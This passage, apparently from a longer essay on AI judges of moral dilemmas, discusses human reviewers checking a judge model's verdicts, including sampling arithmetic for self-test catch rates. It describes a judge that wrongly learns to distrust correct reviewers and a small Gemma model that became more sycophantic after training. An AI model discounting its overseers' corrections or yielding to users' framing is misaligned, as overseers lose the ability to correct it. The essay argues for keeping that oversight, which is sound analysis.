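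The judge also can't safely estimate the reviewer's reliability by itself. If it has a mistaken view of good intentions, it will think that reviewers with the correct view keep getting cases involving them wrong. It will build up a record of these apparent mistakes, much as Roxanne built up a record of her gauge's successes, and conclude that it should trust those reviewers less. The more consistently it applies the mistaken view, the more convincing this record will look.

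It is reasonable to use self-tests to decide where reviewers look first, but not to decide whether anyone may overrule the judge. Reviewers would check the verdicts that failed, plus a random sample of those that passed. Suppose they check 100 of the 840 passes and find 10 errors. That suggests about 84 errors among all the passes, so the test caught roughly 120 of 204 errors, or 59 percent. With a sample this small, the true catch rate could plausibly be from about 45 to 72 percent. A larger sample would narrow the range, and reviewers could also estimate the catch rate for different kinds of error.

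If the catch rate stayed high over many such samples, reviewers could reasonably check fewer passes. They would still have to check some, because the judge or the kinds of dilemma it receives may change. Their estimate of the catch rate also depends on their own verdicts being right. Language models learn from human writing, so reviewers may share some of a model's mistakes and approve them. Reviewers with different backgrounds would reduce this risk, though they would disagree more often about which verdicts are errors.

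A judge can remain open to correction without agreeing with whoever is speaking. After training, the small Gemma model accepted its users' framing more often, although those users hadn't shown that its verdicts were wrong. If the man in the tea dilemma merely insists that he did nothing wrong, he gives the judge no new reason to clear him. A reviewer who has heard from both him and his girlfriend is better placed to correct the verdict, and should be able to do so even if the judge has passed every test it wrote for itself.
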